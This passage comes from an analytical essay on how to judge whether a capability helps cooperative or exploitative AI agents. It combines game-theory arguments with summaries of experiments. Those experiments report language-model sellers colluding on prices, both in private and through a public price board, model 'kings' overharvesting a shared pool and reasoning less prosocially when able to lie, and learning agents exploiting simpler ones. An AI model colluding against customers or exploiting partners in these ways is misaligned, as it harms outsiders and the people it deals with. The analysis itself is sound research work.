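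This is a problem for anyone who wants a capability to favor cooperators "robustly" or in a wide range of environments, because exploiters do better in some population whenever q is above zero. Raising p/q to 10 only lowers the break-even share to 1 in 17, or about 6%. Even if almost everyone cooperates, p/q has to exceed 2 for cooperators to do better, because a successful exploiter gains 4 points over mutual defection and a successful cooperator gains 2.

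The threshold for p/q also depends on the payoffs. If the victim of one-sided defection gets −4 instead of 0, p/q has to exceed 4.5 in an evenly mixed population, so a skill with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 now favors exploiters there too.

If successful dispositions spread, perhaps because developers copy the agents that earn the most, the 20% line is a tipping point. A population that starts above it drifts towards all cooperators, and one that starts below it drifts towards all exploiters, so a funder who releases the same tool a year earlier or later could get the opposite result.

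### Objections to the calculation

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds a case that Gauthier leaves out. Gauthier assumes that two constrained maximizers either recognize each other or both defect, but sometimes only one recognizes the other, and then that one cooperates while the other defects. With the payoffs used here, including this case helps constrained maximizers. Suppose each recognizes the other 90% of the time, independently. They both cooperate 81% of the time, which on Gauthier's simplification gives each an average of 2.62. Counting the one-sided cases raises the average to 2.89, because the payoffs of 5 and 0 from an accidental exploitation add up to more than two payoffs of 1. If the victim gets −4 instead of 0, the average drops to 2.53, so the correction can raise or lower the average depending on the payoffs.

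Franssen's main and more serious objection is that Gauthier imagines someone choosing a disposition while everyone else's stays fixed. Franssen argues that this fits a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, but that two rational actors who are both choosing their dispositions will both become constrained maximizers only under very demanding assumptions.

AI agents are arguably closer to Franssen's rule-followers than people are, since their dispositions come largely from training. But their developers choose which dispositions to train. Suppose two developers each release either a conditional cooperator or an exploiter, again with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. If both release cooperators, each expects 2.6. If only one releases an exploiter, that developer expects 1.8 and the other expects 0.8. If both release exploiters, each gets 1. Neither developer gains by switching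 alone, whether both have released cooperators or both have released exploiters.

This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does. A developer should release the cooperator if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to do the same. The threshold is the same as before, but r is now the developer's belief about its rival. According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), Gauthier had given up several key points of his theory by 1993 and came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point, and that a theory of rational cooperation had to solve an assurance game instead.

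Even the good equilibrium requires each developer to believe that its rival won't quietly change the agent after release, and both to know p and q. *A Multi-Stage Game Model* makes a similar point about Gauthier's agents. How well each can detect the other's disposition has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Otherwise two constrained maximizers who have recognized each other may still defect, because neither is sure that the other has recognized it.

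Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, considers the case where other agents' dispositions depend on one's own. For instance, two companies might build their agents on the same base model, so that choosing a disposition for one makes the same disposition more likely in the other. In the extreme case, every agent meets only its own kind, so cooperators expect a payoff of 2.6 and exploiters get 1, whatever each kind's share of the population.

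The dependence could also run the other way, through who meets whom. Scammers, for example, look for trusting people. Suppose half the population are exploiters and they seek out cooperators, so that 70% of each group's encounters are with the other group. Cooperators then expect 1.34 and exploiters 1.56, compared with 1.70 and 1.40 if meetings were random. The r in Gauthier's condition is the chance that the next partner is a cooperator, and a marketplace could change it by screening its members, without changing anyone's disposition.

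Sobel also gives a three-player example in which recognizing an exploiter doesn't stop it from benefiting. Row and Column are constrained maximizers, a third player, Level, always defects, and all three know this. Row and Column still cooperate, because Row gets 3 that way, while if Row defected, Column would too, and Row would get 2. Level contributes nothing and still benefits. The example disproves Gauthier's claim that arrangements which fail to exclude straightforward maximizers produce no benefits to share. In a group, then, an exploiter can profit even when q is zero, unless the others can exclude it.

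Much of the philosophical literature is instead about whether it is rational to keep an agreement once the other side has kept theirs. Gauthier says it is, because the disposition to keep agreements is worth having. Sobel disagrees, and thinks that whether a disposition is useful to have is separate from whether it is rational. We don't need to settle this to treat cooperators and exploiters as kinds of agent, since that only involves comparing payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes conditional strategies as more convincing when they are designs for agents than when they are intentions that players form during a game, because a player can drop an intention when the time comes to act on it.

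### Exploiters who cooperate

Exploiters may cooperate in a repeated game, and they can have reason to do so in a single round too. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) considers a selfish player who can pay a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. The player expects the partner to cooperate with probability β, but believes that if it decided to defect, the partner would notice with probability α and defect as well. Its expected payoff is βb − c from cooperating and (1 − α)βb from defecting, so it cooperates if αβb is at least c. With b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.8, α must be at least about 42%.

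Capraro and Halpern suggest that people cooperate in anonymous experiments because they carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others can often tell what they intend to do. Only the belief matters in their model, so a player who wrongly believes others can tell still cooperates, but may stop after learning the truth.

Now suppose that developers make AI agents much better at detecting intentions, and everyone knows it. Two selfish agents who would have defected and got 0 each now cooperate and get 2 each. Two conditional cooperators who already trusted each other still get 2 each. On the agent reading, this capability favors exploiters because only their payoffs rose, even though it raised them by making the exploiters stop exploiting anyone. A funder would probably welcome that result, which suggests that the agent reading doesn't always match what funders care about.

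Exploiters like these are also hard to sort, because they look like cooperators until they can defect without a penalty.

### Agents that shape how others learn

In the calculations so far, each agent keeps the same disposition, but agents that learn from experience can change theirs. A naive learner adjusts its behaviour to whatever has paid off and treats the other players as a fixed part of its environment. An opponent-shaping agent takes into account that the others are learning too, and acts to influence what they learn.

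Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, ran several kinds of learner against each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two of them, LOLA (2018) and MFOS (2022), were earlier opponent-shaping methods. LOLA calculates how its behaviour will change the opponent's next learning step. MFOS learns to steer opponents by practising against ones whose learning it can repeatedly restart. The third, the Reciprocator, was new. It keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it and gets an extra reward for responding in kind. Payoffs are negative, with about −1 for steady mutual cooperation and −2 for steady mutual defection.

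| Agent | Against its own kind | Against a naive learner | What the naive learner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.09 | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| MFOS | −1.01 | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 | −1.06 |

Two MFOS agents cooperate almost perfectly. Against a naive learner, MFOS scores −0.65, better than it would under mutual cooperation, while the naive learner scores −1.88. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents with such higher-order shaping abilities cooperate with their equals but readily manipulate simpler agents. MFOS behaves like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. It always pursues its own long-run payoff, and whether it looks like a cooperator or an exploiter depends on its opponent. A test that paired it only with copies of itself would wrongly classify it as a cooperator.

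The naive learner does 0.10 better against MFOS than against another naive learner, while MFOS gains 1.33. So this is closer to lopsided bargaining than to robbery, as it is with the player who commits to cooperate only every other round.

MFOS also scored higher than the Reciprocator against every opponent in the tournament, including the Reciprocator itself (−0.98 versus −1.06), so the Reciprocator would not outscore MFOS in any mix of these agents. This counts against the hope that adding cooperators would always give them the advantage. However, MFOS could observe thousands of training runs against its opponents beforehand, which would rarely be possible outside a laboratory.

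Even the Reciprocator's disposition changes over time. In one set of runs, it first taught a naive learner to cooperate. Once the learner had become predictable, the extra reward for reciprocating faded, and the Reciprocator started exploiting it. The learner then began to defect, which restored the extra reward, and the Reciprocator returned to cooperating. Zhou and colleagues observed this cycle repeatedly, so whether the Reciprocator counted as a cooperator would have depended on when someone checked.

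### The same model as worker and king

Those agents were small networks trained on a single game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave language models unequal power over a shared resource and observed how they used it. The design follows Cox, Ostrom and Walker's experiment with human subjects.

Four copies of one model share a pool that starts at $120. In each of up to 12 rounds, an agent can take up to $30 in steps of $3. Whatever remains doubles, up to a limit of $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left. An agent that takes another $3 therefore gains 1 from what it took and loses 0.75 from the smaller pool, for a net gain of 0.25, while each of the other three loses 0.75.

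In the first version, all four are equal citizens who choose at the same time. In the second, one is a boss, who chooses last after seeing what the other three took. In the third, a king also chooses last but can take everything left. In the fourth, the king also tells the others the size of the pool beforehand and can lie about it.

The table gives results for six of the eleven models. The first four columns show how often, out of five runs, the pool lasted all 12 rounds. The last two compare what an average citizen earned among equals with what all four agents together earned under a king who couldn't lie.

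| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie | One citizen among equals | All four under a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 263 | 953 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 231 | 185 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 258 | 42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 230 | 62 |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 232 | 551 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 153 | 54 |

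Across all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The boss has the same $30 limit as everyone else, so for some models, letting one agent move last and see what the others had done was enough to lower survival. The more the dominant agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed (a correlation of −0.86).

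Five of the six models are cooperators according to the first column, but most of them are not according to the third. They don't fit the definition of an exploiter very well either, because taking more for themselves didn't benefit them. For four of the six models, the king and his three subjects together earned less than one ordinary citizen did among equals. GPT-4o-mini's king typically took nearly everything in the first round, and the whole group ended up with 42. Even if the king had kept all of it, he would have had far less than the 258 he would have earned as a citizen.

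In a separate test, Borah asked the six models to choose between taking the maximum now and following a sustainable plan that earned more over several rounds. Each model chose correctly at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also correctly answered every question about how much an agent could sustainably take, so it had the skill but didn't use it as king.

The successful kings are harder to classify. In runs where the pool survived to the end, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took very little in the early rounds and then a large share in the last one, when there were no later rounds to protect. A patient exploiter would do the same. GPT-4o's perfect record as king therefore fits either a cooperator or a patient exploiter, and only the final round gives evidence about which it is.

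Borah also had people classify 360 samples of the models' written reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. GPT-4o's reasoning was prosocial in 87% of samples as a subject and 90% as a king, but only 50% as a king who could lie. GPT-5's reasoning became entirely individualistic in that last role. With ten samples per model in each role and condition, the exact percentages don't mean much, and a model's written reasoning may not drive its choice. Still, GPT-4o's reasoning became less prosocial when it gained the ability to lie, not the power to take everything.

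The study is limited because each model had only five runs in each version, the agents couldn't talk to or punish one another, and several of the models are now old. Models from different companies might also treat each other differently than four copies of the same model would.

### If the capability changes the agent

The agent reading requires holding dispositions fixed. If getting the capability turns a cooperator into an exploiter, there are at least three ways to hold dispositions fixed, and they lead to different answers.

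Suppose two agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and get 3 each. One then gains the ability to defect without the other noticing in time, and uses it, so it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. If we sort the agents by what they were before, both are cooperators, their average payoff has dropped from 3 to 2.5, and there are no exploiters to compare them with. If we sort them by what they are afterwards, an exploiter has gained 2 and a cooperator has lost 3. The second description is closer to what most people would say happened, but it implies that the capability created the group it favors, and "favors exploiters" is an odd way to describe that.

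The third option is to define a disposition as everything an agent would do in every position it might occupy. Then the capability never changes the disposition. The first agent was always one that would cheat if it could get away with it, and GPT-5 was always a model that would ruin the commons as king. This keeps the agent reading consistent, but nobody can sort the agents without first testing them with the capability. A developer could do this in a simulation before release. But if the capability gives agents enough power, few may remain in the cooperator group.

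Gauthier's condition helps show how much a mistake here could matter. Suppose half the agents in a market are conditional cooperators, and a new tool lets everyone recognize others with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. An evaluation that held dispositions fixed would predict 1.70 for cooperators and 1.40 for exploiters, so the tool would pass. But if using the tool turns four out of five cooperators into exploiters, only 10% of the market still cooperates. The remaining cooperators then expect 0.98 and the exploiters 1.08, so the tool fails. The converts also expect less than the 1.70 they would have expected if all of them had remained cooperators.

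## Cooperation and exploitation as kinds of act

Another way to read the phrase is to ignore what kind of agent someone is and compare the things an agent can do. On this act reading, a capability favors cooperation over exploitation if it raises the payoff of cooperating by more than it raises the payoff of exploiting, for whoever holds it. If u(cooperate) and u(exploit) are what the holder gets from each act, the condition is

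Δ[u(cooperate) − u(exploit)] > 0,

where Δ stands for the value with the capability minus the value without it.

Classifying acts is sometimes easier than classifying agents. For example, we can easily classify each move of a patient exploiter who cooperates for years and then cheats, even though it is hard to classify the agent as a whole. But the payoffs of cooperating and defecting both depend on what the partner does, so we have to hold the partner's move fixed when comparing them. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, cooperating yields 2 less than defecting if the partner cooperates (3 instead of 5) and 1 less if the partner defects (0 instead of 1).

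### A contract that only exploiters need

Suppose two agents can sign an enforceable contract before they play, under which an agent who defects while the other cooperates must pay the other a fine. This raises u(cooperate) − u(exploit) by the amount of the fine whatever the partner does, because an agent pays the fine if it defects against a cooperator and receives it if it cooperates with a defector.

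| Fine | u(cooperate) − u(exploit) against a cooperator | Against a defector | What two self-interested agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −1 | Both defect and get 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Both defect and get 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | One defects and gets 3.5, the other cooperates and gets 1.5 |
| 3 | +1 | +2 | Both cooperate and get 3 |

All three fines favor cooperation on the act reading, but a fine of 0.5 changes nobody's behaviour and so nobody's payoff. A fine of 1.5 turns the dilemma into a game like chicken, where each agent wants to defect if the other will cooperate. To predict what agents will do, we need to know whether the difference becomes positive, but the act reading depends only on whether it increases.

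Suppose cooperators in a population already find each other and earn 3, while exploiters meet each other and earn 1. Everyone then gets access to the contract with a fine of 3. The exploiters sign it, cooperate and earn 3, while the cooperators still earn 3. The contract favors cooperation as an act by 3 points, but only the exploiters gain from it.

The contract leaves nobody worse off, so a funder who cares about welfare should be pleased, but it also removes the cooperators' advantage. Before the contract, cooperators earned 3 and exploiters earned 1, so developers had a reason to copy the cooperators. They no longer have that reason, and if enforcement breaks down later, there may be more exploiters than there would have been without the contract.

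*CoopEval* tested contracts like this with six language models, which were told to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas. Without a contract, all the newer models defected almost every time, including two that weren't reasoning models. In the contract version, each agent could propose payments between the players, vote on the proposals, and then accept or reject the winning proposal. Contracts raised the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is what everyone gets from universal defection and 1 is what everyone gets from universal cooperation.

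GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the only one that still cooperated about half the time without a contract (though it rarely did in the public goods game). Contracts raised its score by 0.58, from −0.13 to 0.45. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, a consistent defector, gained 1.01. The difference between these two models fits the example above, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only 0.45, and it had also defected without contracts. GPT-4o may not have been much of a cooperator, since it sometimes worked out the best move and then randomized anyway to stay unpredictable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contracts make cooperation worthwhile, but only weak evidence about which kind of agent they help most.

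In a simulation where users kept switching to whichever models earned the most, the average payoff fell to 0.02 without any mechanism and rose to almost exactly 1 with contracts. This is a good reason to care about the act reading, because under that kind of pressure the behaviour with the highest payoff survives, whatever dispositions the agents started with.

### A threat that helps cooperators

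The two readings can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose every cooperator faces an exploiter who fools it, so the cooperator gets 0 and the exploiter gets 5. Everyone then gains the power to destroy 3 points of a partner's earnings after the game, and the cooperators announce that they will use it on anyone who cheats them. If the exploiters believe the threat and don't make threats of their own, each now expects 2 from cheating and 3 from cooperating, so it cooperates and both players get 3. The cooperators have gained 3 and the exploiters have lost 2, so on the agent reading this power favors cooperators.

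But the cooperators are using threats to get something from others, which is how Dafoe and colleagues define coercion, and they gain at the exploiters' expense. If we therefore count the threat as the exploitative act, the power raises its payoff from 0, when the threat was empty, to 3. A cooperator who makes no threat still gets 0, so on the act reading the power favors exploitation by 3 points.

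One could argue that a threat which leads to mutual cooperation is a cooperative act. The contract makes this more plausible, because an exploiter who cheats loses 3 points and ends up with 2 under either the threat or the contract. The main differences are that the exploiter agreed to the contract beforehand and that the fine goes to the victim. Dafoe and colleagues describe legal contracts as a way for each party to submit to punishment, and they point out that cooperation often depends on coercive powers, including the state's monopoly on violence. So whether the ability to punish favors cooperation as an act depends largely on what we call punishment.

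### Larger groups

With more than two agents, the difference between the payoffs of cooperating and defecting can vary with the number of others who cooperate. A Schelling diagram plots each payoff as a curve against that number. On the act reading, a capability favors cooperation if it raises the cooperation curve relative to the defection curve. The same capability might favor cooperation when most others cooperate and defection when few do.

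Suppose five agents share a river. An agent who cleans it loses 3 points and produces 5 points of benefit, which all five share equally. The cleaner gets 1 point back, so cleaning leaves an agent 2 points worse off than not cleaning. If the agents learn to clean twice as well, a cleaner gets 2 points back and is only 1 point worse off. The skill therefore favors cooperation, and it has no other use. But if only one agent cleans, the skill raises that agent's score from −2 to −1 and each of the four free riders' scores from 1 to 2, so the free riders get four fifths of the added benefit without ever using the skill.

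The skill does make it easier to organize a group. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines the minimum viable coalition as the smallest number of cooperators who would each do better than if everyone defected. In this example, better cleaning reduces that number from four to two.

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a more complicated version of this problem. Five agents collect apples, which grow only if a shared river is clean enough. To clean it, the agents must first discover which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. They made nearly all their discoveries in the first two of five trials, and almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first. For several models the gains then shrank, and fewer and fewer agents cleaned the river. In groups that mixed different models, one cooperative agent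 kept the river productive but earned less as a result. In a second game, where agents harvest a shared orchard that regrows more slowly as they deplete it, every team eventually used it up.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

So far, everyone affected has been a player. Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperation inside a group can also harm people outside it, as when criminals use reputation systems on the dark web, bidders fix an auction or students share answers in an exam. In these cases better cooperation is itself the problem, even if nobody uses the skill to deceive or threaten a partner.

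Price fixing is the standard example of cooperation that harms others. Suppose two sellers each pay 10 per unit for a product that 100 customers want. Sixty customers would pay up to 20 and the other forty up to 14. If competition keeps the price at 11, everyone buys, the sellers make 100 between them, and the customers get 660 more in value than they pay. If the sellers agree to charge 18, only sixty customers buy. The sellers now make 480, and the customers get only 120 more in value than they pay. The sellers gained 380 by cooperating, and the customers lost 540.

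Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described an experiment with a similar market. Three to eight AI agents sold the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. This is a Bertrand game, in which customers go to the cheapest seller and competition should push prices down towards the sellers' costs. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

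Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents still colluded. They could see each other's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny. A board like this makes undercutting less attractive because rivals can respond at once. In the example above, each seller makes 240 a day at a price of 18. A seller who charges slightly less takes nearly all of the 480, but if the rival matches the cut the next day, the gain lasts only one day and a price war follows. So on the act reading, both the channel and the board favor cooperation between sellers, and a developer who removed only the channel would not have protected the customers.

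Anthropic's agents were probably unusually good at colluding because they were so similar. The same post reports that agents running on one model tend to make the same choices, which can eliminate competition. Similar agents don't always cooperate, though, and those with conflicting instructions sabotaged each other's work. Anthropic doesn't say how much prices rose, so it is hard to tell how much damage the collusion would have done.

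*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measures collusion among sellers run by language models. When the sellers' objective included future profits, prices were 22% higher with two sellers, 36% higher with three, 11% higher with four and only 3% higher with five. Sellers whose objective was only immediate profit priced competitively. Collusion also failed when language models faced sellers using Q-learning, a simpler trial-and-error method, because the Q-learning sellers couldn't interpret the language models' attempts to coordinate. Outside the laboratory, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a study of German petrol stations that began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Where two stations competed, the algorithms raised margins by 28%.

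Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless expect large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. One of their arguments is that cooperators benefit directly, while the harm to outsiders is a side effect and will often be smaller. But when sellers cooperate to raise prices, the harm is larger than the benefit whenever the higher prices drive customers away. The sellers gain only what the remaining customers overpay, while customers lose that amount plus the benefit of the purchases they no longer make. This argument therefore doesn't work for markets, though their hypothesis could still be right overall, since most cooperation isn't price-fixing.

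### Whose gains count

One response is to define collusion separately and exclude it from cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls collusion unwanted cooperation, without specifying who doesn't want it, and adds that the word usually refers to secretive cooperation at the expense of others. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a more precise 2023 definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues leave out secrecy and intent because the harm is the same without them and an AI system may not have intentions.

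A forum post called *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that no such definition will work, because nearly everyone can claim to be the victim of someone else's cooperation. For example, if a monitoring system catches an AI agent trying to hack a data centre and reports it to a human, the monitor and the human have jointly benefited at the agent's expense. One reply defines collusion as a secret agreement, but another points out that friends who secretly plan a surprise party aren't colluding. The table compares these cases with the sellers on the public board and with a friend who helps you improve a business plan.

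| Case | Do the participants gain? | Is it secret? | Does someone else lose? | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers match each other's high prices in public | Yes | No | Yes, customers | Falls |
| Friends plan a surprise party | Yes | Yes | No | Rises |
| A monitor reports a hacking agent to a human | Yes | No | Yes, the agent | Probably rises |
| A friend improves your business plan | Yes | No | Yes, rival businesses | Probably rises |

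If we count only the participants' gains, all four cases are cooperation. A test for secrecy flags the party, and a test for victims flags the sellers but also the monitor and the friend. Counting the total gain to everyone affected gives the most natural answer in all four cases, but it would also approve of a swindle that raises the total, as successful deception can in the prisoner's dilemma. A better definition would require both that all the participants gain and that the total rises once we include outsiders. The swindle then fails because the person swindled is a participant and loses, and the price-fixing fails because the customers lose more than the sellers gain. Applying this definition still requires deciding who is a participant and estimating what everyone affected gains or loses.

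This choice can reverse which act is cooperative and which is exploitative. Suppose one of the two sellers charging 18 cuts the price to 13 and takes all 100 customers. That seller's profit rises from 240 to 300, the rival loses 240, and the customers gain 340. If only the sellers count, keeping the price high is cooperation and cutting it is exploitation, because the seller who cuts gains 60 at the rival's expense. If everyone counts, cutting the price is cooperation because it raises the total by 160, and keeping it high is exploitation because the sellers gain at the customers' expense. A private channel that discourages price cuts therefore favors cooperation if only the sellers count and exploitation if everyone does, even though the payoffs are the same.

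### Counting acts in Welfare Diplomacy

Researchers measuring cooperation in longer games have to decide which moves count as cooperative. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) points out that cooperativeness in such games is a matter of degree. A researcher might score how aggressive each strategy is, then choose one threshold below which a strategy counts as cooperation and another above which it counts as defection.

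An early example with language models uses the board game Diplomacy. In the ordinary game, seven players negotiate in private and fight over territories called supply centers, and the first to hold 18 wins. One player's win is a loss for everyone else, so lasting cooperation between all seven is impossible. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach et al., 2023) changes the scoring. Each year, players receive a point for every center they hold beyond the number of military units they keep. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and no winner is declared. Everyone can do well by disarming, but a player who disarms is easier to invade.

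Mukobi and colleagues wanted a game where skilled play is "differentially globally cooperative", meaning that it relies more on skills that promote cooperation among all the players than on skills such as betrayal. The word "globally" is there to exclude alliances against other players. They used three main measures:

- Stolen centers are the ones a player takes from another by invasion. Mukobi and colleagues used them as a proxy for skills that undermine cooperation.
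- Nash welfare is the product of all the players' scores.
- Exploitability is how much a player can gain by switching to a strategy designed to take advantage of the others.

Multiplying the scores has an advantage over adding them. The same swindle lowers the product of the payoffs from 1 to 0.

The agents stole far fewer centers than in ordinary Diplomacy, and GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare of the models tested, so it looked like a good cooperator on those two measures. Mukobi and colleagues then added exploiters, which played peacefully until the others had largely disarmed, invaded them using a strategy trained for ordinary Diplomacy, and finally disarmed to collect points. A single exploiter could take advantage of the other players. The language models often kept disarming next to an obviously aggressive neighbour and continued to treat its intentions as peaceful.

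Counting stolen centers also fails to separate punishment from aggression. In a simplified version of the game, Mukobi and colleagues proved that all the players can do better by disarming early if they would jointly seize the centers of anyone who broke the peace. Those seizures count as stealing, just as a surprise attack does. The measure would therefore penalize the skill that the agents lacked, which Mukobi and colleagues call a cooperative capability. They also acknowledged that researchers still needed a measurable way to distinguish cooperation from collusion. We can learn little about current agents from the scores, which come from 2023 models and only five games per condition, but the problem of what to count remains.

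### Do labelled moves predict anything?

Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that experiments with simple dilemmas reveal much about how agents will behave elsewhere, because the games are much simpler than real situations and models react strongly to wording that has no bearing on a game's payoffs. She adds that models have probably read about the prisoner's dilemma in training and may recognize that they are being tested. She also points out that an agent that isn't good at pursuing goals may cooperate only because it hasn't noticed that it would do better by defecting.

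There is evidence for some of these concerns. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put language models in a game about preventing a shared disaster, where each player can contribute to a common fund. When scripted partners made every contribution a loss, the sensible choice was to contribute nothing, but every model still contributed something, and two continued after the outcome was settled. Judged by their contributions alone, these models would seem cooperative, but they were probably following a habit. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) warns that a cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs might reflect only the size of those payoffs or the wording. The language of the prompt sometimes affects cooperation about as much as the choice of model does.

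Tilli's November 2025 point about weak strategic ability already applies less. Most of the models in *CoopEval* defected when that gave them a higher payoff and cooperated when a contract changed the payoffs to favor cooperating, and they mostly cited their own payoffs in their written reasoning. Her other objections are harder to answer, but they apply more to counts of what agents do than to the act reading, because we can calculate u(cooperate) − u(exploit) from a table of payoffs without observing any agents. The calculation can't establish which moves in a real negotiation correspond to the ones in the table, or whether the agents will respond to the payoffs at all.

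Tilli recommends studying individual properties of agents, such as whether they keep commitments that have become disadvantageous, and then testing predictions based on those properties in simulated games. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version of the proposal, adds properties that appear only when agents interact. For example, the learning agent MFOS behaves exploitatively only against simpler learners.

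## Compared with what: who else has the capability

What a capability does for an agent often depends on who else has it. For example, MFOS exploited simpler learners but cooperated with copies of itself.

With one cooperator and one exploiter, the capability can belong to both, to neither, to only the cooperator, or to only the exploiter. Suppose the capability is skill at checking a partner's claims, and the payoffs are as follows, with the cooperator's listed first.

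| | Exploiter lacks the skill | Exploiter has the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator lacks the skill | 2, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Cooperator has the skill | 4, 2 | 3, 4 |

If only the cooperator has the skill, it avoids most swindles. If only the exploiter has it, the skill is less useful because a cooperator's claims are mostly true, but the exploiter still gains a point by choosing its targets better. If both have it, the exploiter can work out which lies would survive a check and so recover some of what it would otherwise lose.

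We can compare these situations in three ways:

- The solo gain is what a side gains by having the capability alone, compared with neither side having it.
- The shared gain is what a side gains when both have the capability, compared with neither having it.
- The catch-up gain is what a side gains by acquiring the capability when its rival already has it.

| | Cooperator | Exploiter | Who gains more |
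|---|---|---|---|
| Solo gain | +2 (from 2 to 4) | +1 (from 5 to 6) | Cooperator |
| Shared gain | +1 (from 2 to 3) | −1 (from 5 to 4) | Cooperator |
| Catch-up gain | +1 (from 2 to 3) | +2 (from 2 to 4) | Exploiter |

The exploiter gains more from catching up because it had more to recover. When only the cooperator acquired the skill, the exploiter dropped from 5 to 2, and catching up recovers two of those three points.

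The right comparison depends on the decision. The solo gain suits a capability that one side can keep to itself, and the shared gain suits a method that researchers publish for everyone. A company that sells the checking tool only to cooperators and is considering selling it to everyone should look at the exploiter's catch-up gain. Selling to everyone would give the exploiter 2 points and take 1 from the cooperator.

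Demand for a capability is a poor guide to whom it favors. Each side here does better with the skill whatever the other side does, so if it is free, both acquire it, and the exploiter ends up with 4 instead of the 5 it would get if neither had it. The exploiter would therefore support a ban that applied to everyone, but without one it would be eager to acquire the skill.

### The same comparisons with real negotiations

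*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports an experiment that covers all four situations. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Language models play both parts and have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. We treat the upgrade from GPT-5-mini to the stronger GPT-5.2 as the capability. Each row below gives the average profits over 240 negotiations.

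| Who has GPT-5.2 | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $655 | $777 |
| Only the buyer | $824 | $680 |
| Only the seller | $562 | $931 |
| Both | $607 | $926 |

The solo gains are similar, $169 for the buyer and $154 for the seller. But the shared gains are −$48 for the buyer and +$150 for the seller, and the catch-up gains are $45 and $247. If both sides upgrade, their total profit rises by about $102, but the buyer is worse off than before. If only the seller upgrades, the buyer does even worse, making $562.

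Which side gains from a shared upgrade also depends on who made the model. When both sides move from OpenAI's mid-tier model to its flagship, the buyer's share of the profit falls from 42% to 38%. When both do the same with Alibaba's Qwen models, the buyer's share rises from 67% to 91%. So "a stronger model" is too coarse a description of this capability. Liang and Xu's agents also differed in role, not disposition, so we can't treat the buyer as a cooperator or the seller as an exploiter.

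A capability can affect outcomes even when nobody uses it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) models two parties, Alice and Bob, who each choose a language model to bargain for them under rules set by a regulator. In one example, the regulator wants the fairest outcome, and Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Then a new model becomes available to both. Under the old rules, Alice would use it and the outcome would be less fair, so the regulator changes the rules. Neither party then uses the new model, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

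Shapira and colleagues calculated the equilibria for more than 50,000 such releases, using records of simulated games between 13 models. Many releases helped one party and hurt the other, and in some settings up to about three in ten of those had this effect through a model that nobody used. The calculations assume rational parties and regulators, so they don't measure how often this happens in real markets. But they are a reason to count a party as having a capability as soon as it could use it.

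### Why gains in coercion might cancel

The hope that cooperative AI research will do more good than harm depends heavily on the shared gain. Dafoe and colleagues defend that hope with an argument about coercion, which has roughly these steps:

1. Research on cooperation unavoidably improves some coercive skills as well.
2. The improvements are widely shared, so an agent's rivals improve too.
3. When both sides get better at coercion, the balance between them hardly changes, just as two chess players who both train hard will win about as often against each other as before.
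4. If coercion destroys things instead of transferring them, each side's fear of the other's response will usually restrain it.
5. Gains in cooperative skill add up or even reinforce each other, and each agent benefits from helping others become better cooperators.
6. So when everyone improves at both, the harms largely cancel and the benefits remain.

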